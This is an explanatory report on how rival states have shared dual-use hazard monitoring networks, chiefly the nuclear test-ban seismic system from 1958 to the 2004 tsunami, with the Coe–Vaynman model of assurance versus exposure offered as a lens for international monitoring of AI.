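# Hazard monitoring networks shared by rival states, and what they suggest for monitoring AI

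## What shared hazard networks are and why rivals hesitate

A hazard monitoring network consists of sensors, data centres and rules through which several states detect a danger and tell each other about it. Weather services have traded readings across borders since the nineteenth century, and in peacetime few governments object to a neighbour knowing their rainfall. Other networks are more awkward because their instruments are dual-use, serving both civilian and military purposes. A seismometer that records earthquakes also records underground bomb tests, and a satellite that photographs a flooded town can photograph the air base beside it. States that spy on each other and plan for war with each other still run several such networks together. Their experience now interests people who want the United States and China to accept some shared monitoring of artificial intelligence (AI), which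 raises the same fear of giving away secrets.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. To detect violations, an organization in Vienna known as the CTBTO runs the International Monitoring System (IMS), a planned worldwide network of 337 facilities that pick up the tremors, sounds and radioactive debris of a nuclear blast. More than 90 percent of the facilities already work (CTBTO, 2026), and all 188 states that have signed the treaty receive the data. The treaty is not yet in force because nine states that must ratify it have not done so, including the United States, Russia and China. But these three have signed, so they still receive the data. Tsunami warning centres now use the network's readings too.

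Satellite operators share images of disasters under the International Charter "Space and Major Disasters", known as the Disaster Charter. The European and French space agencies proposed it after a United Nations conference in 1999, and it began operating in November 2000. When an earthquake, flood or oil spill strikes, the member agencies photograph the area by satellite and provide the images free. Two American agencies joined in 2001 and 2005, China's space agency in 2007 and Russia's in 2013, according to the Charter's *A Global Response to Disasters*. By the end of January 2025, the members had photographed 943 disasters in 136 countries.

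The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which dates to 2014 according to SpaceWatch.Global, pools observations of asteroids that might hit the Earth. According to *IAWN*, from the UN's space office (UNOOSA), the network keeps a clearing house for sightings and recommends the levels of danger at which a warning must go out. Joining takes little more than a signed statement of intent. The 88 signatories on IAWN's *Membership* list include a lone observer in West Berkshire, NASA, China's space agency and several institutes of the Russian Academy of Sciences.

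### Assurance and exposure

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, and they disagreed mainly over the number of on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Seismology at the time could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors sometimes had to be able to visit the site. But foreign inspectors on Soviet soil could also observe things unrelated to testing. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on arms control and AI, points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, not figures from technical experts. The talks failed, and the treaty the two sides signed later that year left out underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive checks.

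The Soviet side feared what this report calls exposure, the loss a state suffers when a rival learns something through monitoring that it can use against that state. Seismic stations create exposure even without inspectors. A sensitive station inside a nuclear power's territory can reassure others that the state is not testing, but if the state does test, the same station helps them estimate how large the bomb was.

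Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a theory of arms control on this difficulty. Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could in principle save the money by agreeing to the outcome the race would produce. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman consider this incomplete, because a state that is not cheating can prove it by letting the other side inspect. They set out to explain why states so seldom allow inspections.

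Their model has two states. One, call it B, could arm, and the other, A, watches. In a deal, A offers B better terms on whatever they are disputing, and B agrees not to arm. If A catches B cheating, the better terms stop. Slightly compressed, the condition for B to keep its word is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance that A detects an attempt to arm, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in a given period, and k is the cost of the attempt. S is the surplus the two sides create by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is the most A can offer as a reward. G is what B gains from being newly armed, compared with being caught and punished, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the reward B puts at risk, multiplied by the chance that the cheating comes to light, either because it succeeds and becomes obvious or because A notices first. The right side is the expected gain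 from cheating, minus its cost. When τ is zero, B loses its reward only if it has already got its weapon. As τ rises, cheating becomes less attractive, and above some minimum level B does better to comply. Coe and Vaynman call that minimum the transparency requirement.

If A can reach the minimum level of monitoring with its own spies and satellites, B doesn't have to give it any access. Otherwise B must let A see more, and A will also learn things that improve its prospects in a war or an arms race. Past a certain point, A would rather use that knowledge than honour the deal. B expects this, so it refuses to allow that much access. The security requirement is that monitoring stay below this limit. A deal with cooperative monitoring is possible only if the minimum A needs is below the maximum B will allow.

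If monitoring revealed only compliance, the model would always yield a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. Agreement fails in the model because monitoring can also expose other secrets, not because states want to hide the banned weapon. The two authors expect this trade-off to be worst where a state is closed in general and where the inspected sites belong to its army or security services.

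Iraq in the 1990s fits this well. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein's life, and he slept in the palaces large enough to conceal a laboratory. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while helping people who wanted to overthrow him. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving way to the inspectors would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

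Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its forces because the Admiralty did not want anyone to learn how depleted its stocks of war material were. The naval treaties of the same period did not require inspectors, because battleships took years to build and spies could easily count them. The United States and the Soviet Union later found a way to limit what inspections of medium-range missiles revealed. In the early 1980s Washington proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower access, and the American side devised a sensor for a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

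Coe and Vaynman report that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure measures how big the races were, but not what share of them the trade-off caused, and the authors chose the settings themselves. The Iraqi tapes are better evidence because they record the decision-makers giving their reason.

### When the civilian and the military look alike

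Daley pairs this theory with later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023), who ask which technologies make the trade-off worse. Their first measure is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civilian one. If the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely to be sure of anything. Their second is integration, or how widely the technology runs through a state's armed forces and economy. Inspecting a widely integrated technology also reveals much else about the state. Technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widely integrated fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a dead zone, where almost no arms control agreement has emerged.

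A missile silo is large, fixed and hard to mistake for a civilian building. A fermenter, in Daley's example, may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may hold many trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Nuclear power falls between these cases. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors must go inside, but they learn little there about tanks or submarines, and most states have accepted them. Satellites became harder to tell apart from weapons over time. In the 1960s the superpowers thought they could recognise an orbiting weapon, and they banned nuclear weapons in orbit without any inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft able to repair a satellite could also wreck one, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons ended without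 an agreement.

The two accounts differ on one important case, although Vaynman co-wrote both. A proposed freeze on long-range missiles failed in 1964, but the first strategic arms agreement succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on changes in how the Soviet Union deployed its missiles. By 1972 it was putting them in hardened silos and launching its space rockets from separate, well-known sites, which made photographs of the same quality easier to interpret. Both changes probably helped, and the evidence does not cleanly separate their effects.

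By the logic of the dead zone, hazard networks should be very hard to agree on, because all they produce is data from dual-use instruments. A seismic record contains both civilian and military information, and a rival can't inspect one without seeing the other. But unlike most arms control data, this data has a large civilian use, which gives a government a reason to share it that does not depend on trusting its rival.

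They also handle secrets differently from the monitor that Coe and Vaynman recommend as one remedy, a third party that gets full access and tells each side only whether the other is complying. The CTBTO is a third party, but its International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna sends member states the raw readings as well as its own analysis. A government that hosts a station must therefore assume that its rivals' experts will study its readings for whatever they can find.

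### States that can see for themselves

Governments also watch each other without asking, using their own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which diplomats call national technical means. The strategic arms agreement of 1972 relied on these means. In the model, states don't need cooperative monitoring where their own means are good enough.

The states with the best instruments gain the least from joining a hazard network, though their membership often matters most to everyone else. A small country without its own seismic service learns a great deal from the International Data Centre (IDC), while the United States learns less because it already collects so much data.

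A strong state may still value a shared network because it can cite the network's readings in public while keeping its own methods secret. Coe and Vaynman mention work by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson on the dilemma governments face when they catch a cheat, since publishing the evidence can ruin the source it came from. Publishing a shared network's readings doesn't create this problem, because everyone already knows where the stations are. Joining also exposes only what rivals could not already see, so a state under constant watch by foreign satellites gives away less than one that has stayed hidden.

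### The participation condition

These considerations fit into one line. A state stays in a network as long as

v + b − c − e > 0

In this formula, v is the assurance the state gains beyond what its own means provide, b is the civilian benefit it would lose by leaving, c is the cost of taking part, and e is the exposure. For a great power, c usually matters least. The CTBTO's annual budget is about $130 million, and Coe and Vaynman leave the cost of monitoring out of their model because it is negligible compared with the cost of arming. The argument is mostly about e and whether v and b can outweigh it.

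The key term is b, which counts only the civilian benefit that a state would lose by leaving the network. Any benefit that outsiders also receive gives it no reason to stay.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a state in the network gains assurance worth 2, pays a cost of 1 and suffers exposure of 3. On security grounds alone its net benefit is −2, so it would leave. The network also provides a civilian service worth 5 to it, such as early warning of tsunamis. If outsiders still receive 4 of that 5, then b, the part the state would lose by leaving, is 1. The sum is 2 + 1 − 1 − 3 = −1, and the state leaves. If outsiders receive only 2 of the same 5, b is 3, the sum is +1, and the state stays. With these numbers, the state stays only if outsiders get less than 3. If relations sour and exposure rises from 3 to 4, that threshold drops to 2, and the state that had been staying no longer has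 a positive reason to.

Governments do not actually make this calculation, and the formula is crude in at least two ways. It treats leaving as all or nothing, although a state can remain a member and quietly stop sending data. It also ignores how a departure affects the network. If a state that hosts many of the sensors leaves, the service it hopes to keep using from outside gets worse, so leaving is less attractive for a large contributor than for a small one. The formula cannot settle whether such benefits keep states in agreements, which is a statistical question.

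The formula does show a conflict between protecting people and keeping states in the network. A warning does the most good when it reaches everyone in danger, members or not. But the more freely warnings are shared, the smaller b becomes, and the less any state loses by leaving. Withholding warnings from non-members would strengthen the network but might kill people. The CTBT's signatories faced a version of this problem in 2005, when they argued over how freely to share their data.

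A network can usually withhold only part of its benefit from countries outside it. According to CTBTO's *Tsunami Early Warning*, the data go in near-real time to warning centres in signatory states, and 23 centres in 22 countries have signed up, including centres in the United States and Russia but not China. Each country then issues its own public alerts, which spread beyond its borders. After the Japanese earthquake of 2011, the Pacific centres that used the data warned Japan's neighbours and the wider region. A country that left would therefore still get tsunami warnings, but it would lose direct access to readings that arrive up to three minutes sooner than those from some other sources. Three minutes can matter a great deal to people on a beach, but keeping them seems a weak reason to stay for a government that has decided its secrets are at risk.

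The Disaster Charter gives even more to non-members. Since 2012, national disaster authorities have been able to apply for the right to call on the satellites even if their country's space agency is not a member, and 98 organisations in 87 countries now hold it. For a member, then, b is close to zero, so under the formula it stays only if exposure is also small. The rules help keep exposure small. Each agency lists the satellites it has available and promises only its "best endeavours" in using them (International Charter Space and Major Disasters, *Text of the Charter*, 2000). The scheme excludes emergencies caused by armed conflict, as Danzeglocke told a United Nations symposium on behalf of the German space agency (*International Charter 'Space and Major Disasters'*, 2018). A member can leave on 180 days' notice, and the Charter asks it to try to keep contributing even then.

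## 1958 to 2004: building a network to detect nuclear tests

The 1963 treaty left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. That dispute grew out of a technical plan both sides had accepted in 1958. From 1 July to 21 August that year, scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada met scientists from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania in Geneva to work out how to detect a secret nuclear test. Herbert Scoville gives an inside account of this Conference of Experts in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an article the CIA released in 1993.

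The experts proposed a worldwide system of control posts that would detect pressure waves in air and water, collect radioactive debris, record seismic waves, and pick up the radio pulse from a blast. They expected these methods to detect explosions in the atmosphere or the sea fairly easily. But a deep underground explosion sends only a tremor to distant instruments, and earthquakes send tremors too, so the need to detect underground tests determined how many posts the system required. The Western team first calculated that monitoring explosions of one kiloton (the energy of a thousand tons of chemical explosive, about a fifteenth of the Hiroshima bomb) would take about 650 stations. The Soviet team thought 100 would be enough. Both teams then raised the threshold to five kilotons. The Western team wanted 160 to 170 land stations for this and the Soviet team wanted 130, but the Soviets accepted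 the Western figure shortly before the conference closed.

The plan called for 15 to 20 posts on Soviet soil, each with at least 30 people. Scoville estimated that it would still leave 20 to 100 events a year that nobody could distinguish from explosions without visiting the site.

For weeks, Scoville noted, the Soviet side opposed using aircraft to collect debris, though aircraft did this better than ground stations. It agreed only on the understanding that each country would fly its own planes over its own territory, with foreign observers aboard. It also opposed a Western proposal to detect very high-altitude explosions by radio, probably, Scoville thought, because radio equipment could be used for spying. But it pressed throughout for a system sensitive enough to detect a one-kiloton explosion, which a government planning to cheat would hardly have done. Scoville, an American intelligence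 officer with strong professional reasons to suspect cheating, concluded that the Soviets were trying to keep out observers and overflights and had no plan for secret tests. Coe and Vaynman's model predicts this pattern.

The agreement did not last. American underground tests that autumn showed that such explosions were harder to identify than the experts had assumed, and a US government record in the ICAAD archive states that the conclusions on underground tests needed substantial revision. By then the Soviets had embraced the plan, and Time magazine reported that they refused for months to listen to the new evidence. The two sides also disagreed about who should staff the posts. According to *Deadlock at Geneva*, a 1959 newspaper report in the Papers Past archive, the Soviet delegates asked how they could trust international staff not to blacken the Soviet Union's name or cover up Western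 cheating. The Americans and British answered that only international staff could make the system reliable.

Nobody built the posts. The network's designers had expected it to monitor the whole world down to magnitude 4. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a keynote lecture by an Italian seismologist who took part in the later talks, compares it with other networks and suggests that it could have done better, reaching about magnitude 3.

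### American instruments in sixty countries

The US government responded by funding better seismology. According to Tripathy-Lang and Bohon's *Global seismographic networks part I*, an expert panel recommended $18 million a year for the field, which had received about $0.7 million before 1960. The money came through Vela Uniform, a Pentagon research programme, and part of it went into the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network (WWSSN).

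Until then, observatories had used their own instruments, which responded differently to ground motion, so records from Tokyo and Rome were hard to compare. The new network gave every station the same six seismometers and an accurate clock. Each record began and ended with a calibration pulse that showed how the instrument was responding. The National Academies' *The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network* counts 123 original stations. Vela Uniform contributed about $9 million, American institutions another $2.7 million, and foreign scientific organisations perhaps more than $6.5 million. A central office in Washington copied the records onto microfilm for researchers.

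Earth science benefited greatly. During the 1960s, the number of earthquakes that seismologists routinely located rose by a factor of three to five, as did the precision of the locations. On a map, the earthquakes fell into narrow belts, which turned out to be the edges of the moving plates that make up the Earth's outer shell. The share of inconsistent readings of which way a fault had slipped fell from about 20 percent to under 1 percent. This allowed seismologists to confirm a prediction of the new theory of plate tectonics, that the two sides of certain ocean fractures move in the opposite direction to the one given in textbooks.

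The rivals did not share this network. According to *Seismograph diplomacy* (Lund Jacobsen, 2020), the United States presented the stations to host countries as an advance in basic science and did not disclose their full surveillance purpose. It invited Eastern Bloc organisations, but they stayed out, as did China, France and French-speaking African countries. Each issue of the network's newsletter included a world map, and the blank over the Soviet Union made Moscow look as if it was refusing to help science.

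The embarrassment was not enough to bring the Soviets in. They risked exposing a good deal by hosting American instruments, and they probably lost little by staying out, since copies of the records were easy to obtain. In terms of the participation condition, the civilian benefit was large, but countries that stayed out could hardly be excluded from it.

The network's civilian benefits did not secure its funding. When the Pentagon withdrew its support in the late 1960s, the stations nearly failed, and civilian agencies patched together enough money to keep them going. By the mid-1970s, technicians had not visited three quarters of the stations in five years.

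The United States also wanted to monitor Soviet test sites from closer range, and the rock of southern Norway carries seismic waves from them unusually well. Under a 1968 agreement, it paid for a seismic array there, 110 kilometres across. An array is a group of seismometers whose records are combined to make signals easier to detect. Computers shift each record in time to match a wave arriving from a chosen direction, then add the records together. The signal grows because it is alike in every record, while the background noise mostly cancels because it differs between them.

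The agreement allowed open sharing of the data. PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute, notes that the array also interested the Americans because Soviet instruments would presumably miss the same American tests that it missed. When researchers later compared the array's recordings with both countries' test records, they found that it had missed no tests.

### Expert meetings in Geneva

After an inconclusive meeting of experts at the Geneva disarmament conference in 1973, two young Swedish defence researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, decided that occasional meetings would never produce a monitoring system. Sweden proposed a standing group, and in July 1976 the conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Seismologists from the United States, the Soviet Union, both German states, India, Pakistan and other countries attended its early sessions. The group's mandate was to study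 how to monitor a test ban, while diplomats would decide whether to have one.

The main source for what followed is *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* (2022), a history by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna of the Norwegian institute that runs the array. All three worked there, and Frode Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary for all of its twenty years, so they are well informed and inclined to think the effort worthwhile.

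The group's first report, in March 1978, proposed a network of more than fifty observatories that would exchange readings over the World Meteorological Organization's telecommunication system, which already carried weather data across the Iron Curtain. It divided the data into two levels. Level I was a few numbers for each tremor, such as its arrival time, strength and dominant frequency. Level II was the waveform, the full recorded trace, which stations would send only on request and only for events of special interest.

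The split suited the slow telex lines of the 1970s, and it also limited how much each state revealed. A foreign expert can learn from a few numbers that something happened and roughly where. The waveform lets that expert redo the analysis and judge independently what the event was and how large. The Soviet Union and its allies were cautious and preferred small steps. The first global trial, which ran from 15 October to 14 December 1984, exchanged only basic readings, from 75 stations in 37 countries. Centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, each analysed the data, so neither superpower had to rely on the other's analysis.

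### A rescue system that gave little away

While the seismologists made slow progress, engineers from the same rival states took only a few years to build a working satellite system for detecting emergency radio beacons. By the mid-1970s more than 250,000 American aircraft carried these beacons, but there was no reliable way to detect their signals. *Cospas-Sarsat 1979-2009* (Levesque, 2009), an anniversary history by the head of the system's secretariat, describes how the United States, Canada and France set out to detect them by satellite. Soviet maritime agencies were working on a similar system for ships. In November 1979 agencies from the four countries signed a memorandum in Leningrad to make the two projects compatible. The partners ratified it in 1980, even though Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan the month after the signing.

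The method uses the Doppler effect. A beacon transmits at a steady frequency, and a satellite receives the signal at a slightly higher frequency while approaching and a slightly lower one while moving away. A computer on the ground uses the change in frequency to calculate the beacon's position. The United States supplied weather satellites to carry the equipment, Canada the repeaters that relay the signal to the ground, and France the processors that handle beacon data on board, according to Salem Press. The Soviet Union put the same type of equipment on its Kosmos satellites.

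Under the memorandum, the partners exchanged no money and transferred no technology. They had to share signal formats and orbits so that any ground station could use any satellite, but a receiver tuned to a distress frequency reveals almost nothing about the satellite carrying it. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in June 1982. On 10 September, a ground station in Ottawa picked up a signal relayed by that satellite, and rescuers found three survivors of a light aircraft crash in British Columbia.

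By mid-1984 the system had helped save more than 255 people. In 1988 the four governments turned the arrangement into a formal agreement that provided alerts free to all states, and Russia took over the Soviet obligations in January 1992. By 2009 more than 27,000 people had been rescued.

The four providers gained little that non-members did not, since rescue alerts went to everyone. But their exposure was close to zero, so staying was still worthwhile. Cospas-Sarsat's trouble was funding. Levesque writes that the founders valued the 1988 agreement mainly because it eased the political pressure that returned whenever a new satellite payload needed funds. The comparison with seismology is imperfect, because a beacon's signal cannot reveal the size of a warhead to a rival, but it suggests that Cold War hostility alone did not prevent shared monitoring.

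### Moscow changes course

In July 1986, a little over a year after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, the Soviet ambassador to the disarmament conference proposed that countries exchange waveforms routinely. Soviet experts began to attend technical workshops outside Geneva, which they had stayed away from for years, and a delegation toured the Norwegian facilities in May 1987. Chinese experts had made their first visit in September 1986. The Soviet government also started to announce each of its nuclear tests the day after it took place.

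Another dispute was still poisoning relations. In 1974 the two superpowers had agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, and many Americans believed that the Soviets were breaking the limit. Seismologists estimate an explosion's size, or yield, from its magnitude with a formula of the type

m = a + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a is a constant that depends on the rock. The Nevada test site lies in young, active crust that absorbs much of the energy. The Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, lies in old, stable crust that transmits it well, so a is larger there. Suppose that the true difference is 0.35 and an analyst ignores it. The analyst then overstates every Soviet yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9, and a lawful test of 100 kilotons looks like one of 290.

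An explosion of known size at each site could settle the matter. At their Washington summit in December 1987, the two sides agreed to hold the Joint Verification Experiment, with tests in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Each side brought its own instruments to the other's test. The United States favoured CORRTEX, which used a cable buried close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and electrical pulses along the cable show how fast the intact part is getting shorter, which depends on the yield. In a statement (Reagan Library, 1988), the White House called the method effective and non-intrusive and urged Moscow to accept its routine use.

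The experiment was very intrusive by the standards of seismology. American military transport planes crossed thousands of miles of Soviet territory to deliver the equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. The Soviets also let the Americans bring their own rig to drill at Semipalatinsk. The experiment gave scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories their first chance to work together, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

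The two explosions had similar yields, but a small array in Norway measured magnitude 5.1 for the Nevada test and 6.9 for the Soviet one. Seismologists at the Norwegian institute had meanwhile found that the Lg wave, which travels through the Earth's crust, gave a better measure of yield. They used it to estimate the Soviet yield at once and found it consistent with the limit. Ringdal and colleagues report that the controversy over yields then ended. The 1974 treaty came into force in 1990, after the two governments had agreed on a verification protocol.

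One intrusive visit had made remote monitoring far more trustworthy. The visit was possible because each side gave the other the same access and exposed only what it chose to, on two agreed days.

### From trial network to treaty

The Group of Scientific Experts held a second global trial from 22 April to 9 June 1991, with 60 stations in 34 countries and a fourth data centre in Canberra. This time the stations exchanged waveforms, and traffic reached 3.1 megabytes a day. Console notes that today's system moves 36 gigabytes. The trial convinced the group that a real system should have a single centre. By then a single centre no longer required one superpower to trust the other's analysts blindly, because every participant could examine the underlying data.

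A third trial started in January 1995, during the treaty talks, and ran until early 2000. By the end, 60 countries were contributing data from 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations. The United States hosted the trial's only centre, in Arlington, which had a staff of about 50 and cost around $30 million a year. It then donated the software to the CTBTO in Vienna. Participants paid their own costs, though some richer countries helped others to join.

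The negotiators in Geneva kept much of this design, including most of the list of primary seismic stations. They considered a dedicated satellite system but dropped it because of what Ringdal and colleagues call "a frightening price tag". India, which wanted the text to commit the nuclear powers to disarm by a set date, refused to host stations. The treaty still lists four stations whose country is "to be determined". The United Nations General Assembly adopted the text in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3.

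The scientists had been ready for years before governments wanted a ban. The end of the Cold War opened the way to negotiations, along with the testing moratoria that the Soviet Union declared in 1990 and the United States and Britain in 1992. Because of the trials, the negotiators already had a working design to copy.

### How the network works

The International Monitoring System combines four technologies, and together they cover the places where a state could set off a bomb.

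| Technology | Planned facilities | What it detects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seismic | 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations | Vibrations in rock, mainly from underground explosions |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 stations | Sound waves in the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 stations | Pressure waves in the air, too low for people to hear |
| Radionuclide | 80 stations and 16 laboratories | Radioactive particles and gases |

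Eleven hydroacoustic stations are enough because sound travels so far in water. Scoville's colleagues put the range for even small explosions at 10,000 kilometres. Six of the stations use underwater microphones, and the other five are seismometers on islands, which detect the sound when it strikes a steep shore. Radionuclide stations are much slower than the others because the wind has to carry radioactive material to them, but only they can prove that an explosion was nuclear.

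Suppose a state explodes a bomb in a mountain tunnel.

1. Within minutes, seismic waves reach the primary stations, which send their recordings to the International Data Centre (IDC) continuously.
2. Computers at the IDC pick out the arrivals and work out which of them belong together. The method, which the Norwegian group devised in 1989, covers the globe with a grid of points. For each point, the computer asks how many of the arrivals fit an event at that place and time, and it declares an event where enough of them do.
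3. The IDC requests recordings from auxiliary stations to pin down the location.
4. Analysts review the computer's list and issue a bulletin of events. A second, screened version flags those that depart from what natural events look like.
5. Each signatory's national data centre can draw on the bulletins and on the raw recordings.

Several clues distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. The simplest is depth, since an event tens of kilometres down must be an earthquake because nobody can drill a test shaft that deep. Another is the direction the ground first moves. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so every station should record a push first, whereas a slipping fault pushes toward some stations and pulls away from others. This is why the 1958 experts wanted clear signals from five stations around every event. Earthquakes also generate stronger surface waves than explosions that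 send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior.

A state could try to hide a nuclear test by setting it off just after a large earthquake. The Norwegian array recorded something close to this in September 1979, when a Soviet test of less than a kiloton followed a magnitude 5.8 earthquake in Kamchatka by about a minute. The earthquake swamped the test in the usual frequency band, but the test stood out plainly in a higher one. A state could also muffle the tremor by exploding the bomb in a large cavern. Experiments with small explosions in Sweden in 2000 and 2001 confirmed that the muffling works less well at high frequencies, so a muffled test is harder to detect but could still be detected.

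The designers aimed to detect explosions of about one kiloton anywhere, but in favourable regions the instruments can detect much smaller ones. In December 1988 two Norwegian arrays automatically detected a Soviet test of 0.2 kilotons in Kazakhstan, thousands of kilometres away, clearly enough that they would have picked up a smaller one too. The detection threshold varies with the place, the rock and the background noise at the time. Ringdal and colleagues therefore also calculate the largest explosion that could have gone unnoticed at a given site at a given moment, so that analysts know when to look more closely.

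The CTBTO certified its first station, the Norwegian array, in 2000, and had certified 303 of the 337 facilities by late 2021. Its budget was $105 million in 2005, somewhat less than today's.

### North Korea's six tests

North Korea, which has not signed the treaty, tested nuclear weapons in 2006, 2009, 2013, twice in 2016, and in 2017. The network detected all six, and the organization briefed the signatories on them in special sessions. The first test was the hardest to detect, because its yield was probably under a kiloton and much of the network did not yet exist.

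The radioactive evidence was patchier. Radionuclide stations picked up traces of xenon, a gas that nuclear explosions produce, after the tests of 2006 and 2013, but found nothing conclusive after the one in 2009. A well-sealed tunnel can apparently hold back radioactive material, the only evidence that proves a blast was nuclear. North Korea announced its tests and used a closely watched site, so they were an easier trial of the network than the disputed detections of later years, in which the suspected state denies testing.

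The CTBTO does not declare that any state has conducted a nuclear test. Early in the negotiations, governments insisted on making that judgment themselves. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, has its own staff assess compliance. Each signatory can combine the network's data with its own intelligence. Norway's institute, for instance, gave its government details on each North Korean test that CTBTO staff have no mandate to provide.

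This protects states from accusations by an international body, but it favours those with good seismologists. Ringdal and colleagues worry that developing countries will struggle to assess suspicious events or decide whether an on-site inspection is justified. These inspections can take place only once the treaty enters into force, and each will need 30 votes from a council of 51 states.

### Who could see the data

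The rules on data largely settle the argument of 1959 as the Soviets wanted. Host states own and operate the stations on their territory, so no rival's technicians need to live there. But a host can stop transmitting, as happened at some stations in 2019. In exchange for control of the stations, hosts accept that every party may receive all the data. The Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Releases Test Ban Monitoring Data for Tsunami Warning* (2005) quotes the treaty as obliging the secretariat "to make available all data, both raw and processed" to all states parties.

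Until the end of 2004, only governments that had signed the treaty could subscribe to the network's current readings. India, which had refused to sign, received none. In 2002 the signatories released only old seismic data to the International Seismological Centre, a British non-governmental body that catalogues earthquakes. Data from the trial network had been more widely available. Earthquake agencies used its bulletins, and Console reports that these markedly improved the agencies' own catalogues.

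Scientists and relief organisations kept asking for more of the network's data. Participants at workshops in London, Berlin and the Hungarian town of Sopron discussed using infrasound to warn airliners of volcanic eruptions, and seismic data to direct aid after earthquakes. Little came of these discussions at first, largely because of objections that governments were still raising in early 2005.

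Some governments read the treaty's promise of data to all parties as meaning that nobody else could have it. China and Israel had long taken a cautious line on confidentiality. The United States and others replied that the text does not forbid wider release. The cautious reading had some merit under the participation condition, because it allowed the data's civilian benefits to be withheld from states that did not take part. But withholding data from scientists such as volcanologists cannot have protected much, because any signatory's experts could already study a rival's recordings.

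Other governments feared that the CTBTO would gradually take on disaster warning while the treaty still lacked the ratifications it needed. The organization's provisional status also raised a legal concern. Until the treaty enters into force, the secretariat is officially only building and testing the system, and providing a round-the-clock service to outside users would look much like operating it. These objections were still unresolved when the Indian Ocean tsunami struck on 26 December 2004.

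## From 2004: opening nuclear test data to tsunami warning

Shortly before 01:00 UTC on 26 December 2004, one of the largest earthquakes ever recorded struck under the sea off northern Sumatra. Its tsunami killed around 230,000 people. According to the United Nations' *International Data Centre of Preparatory Commission for CTBTO in Vienna Recorded Sumatra* (2005), 78 stations of the test ban network (71 seismic, six hydroacoustic and one infrasound) recorded the earthquake within seconds to minutes. Only about 130 of the 321 planned stations were sending data to Vienna at the time, so more than half of the working network recorded it.

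Signatories that subscribed to the raw recordings received them in near real time. In and around the stricken region, Australia, Indonesia, Thailand, Kenya, Malawi, Oman and South Africa had national data centres and subscribed. The International Data Centre's own analysis took longer: its first event list to include the earthquake went out on the normal schedule, about two hours after the earthquake, and better lists followed after six and twelve hours. The waves also took about two hours to reach India and Sri Lanka, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Across the Globe, a Warning Sounded*.

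The schedule suited a test ban, because a nuclear test can't be undone and a government loses little by waiting for a better analysis before it responds. But even a faster list would not have been nearly enough for a tsunami warning. The network had no instruments designed to detect a tsunami, and the IDC's software could not work out how a fault had moved, which matters because a fault that lifts the seabed pushes up far more water than one that slides sideways. The Indian Ocean also had no system for turning a seismic reading into an evacuation.

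Staff at the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii, which the United States runs for countries around the Pacific, faced this gap that morning. *Compilation and Analysis of Two Decades Worth of Tsunami Bulletins* (Sardina, McCreery and Fryer, 2017) reconstructs what happened. Eleven minutes after the earthquake, the centre sent other observatories a first magnitude estimate of 8.0, and at 15 minutes it issued an information bulletin for the Pacific. At 65 minutes it raised the estimate to 8.5, still well below the 9.3 that later research settled on. The staff understood the danger and tried to reach emergency managers around the Indian Ocean. Through the State Department, they got useful warnings to some East African countries.

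Under the centre's rules for the Pacific, even the first estimate, which was much too low, would have triggered a warning within 15 minutes for Indonesia, Malaysia, Myanmar and Sri Lanka, and a lesser alert for most of the remaining coasts. All three authors work at the centre and have an interest in showing that it did not fail, but others drew the same conclusion at the time. Masahiro Yamamoto, head of earthquake and tsunami observation at the Japan Meteorological Agency, wrote in the CTBTO's July 2005 newsletter that the region lacked an integrated warning system.

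India was one of the countries the tsunami hit hardest, and it received none of the network's data because it had refused to sign the treaty. Having the data would probably not have saved lives there, because Indonesia and Thailand were receiving the recordings at their national data centres and no adequate warning reached their coasts either. The data could be withheld from countries that had not signed, but it was not yet much use to anyone without warning centres, which the Indian Ocean did not have.

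### The decision of 4 March 2005

Ten weeks after the disaster, the CTBTO's member states held a special session in Vienna and agreed to try sending data to tsunami warning centres. According to the Arms Control Association, this was the first time they had allowed anyone other than signatories to have current data.

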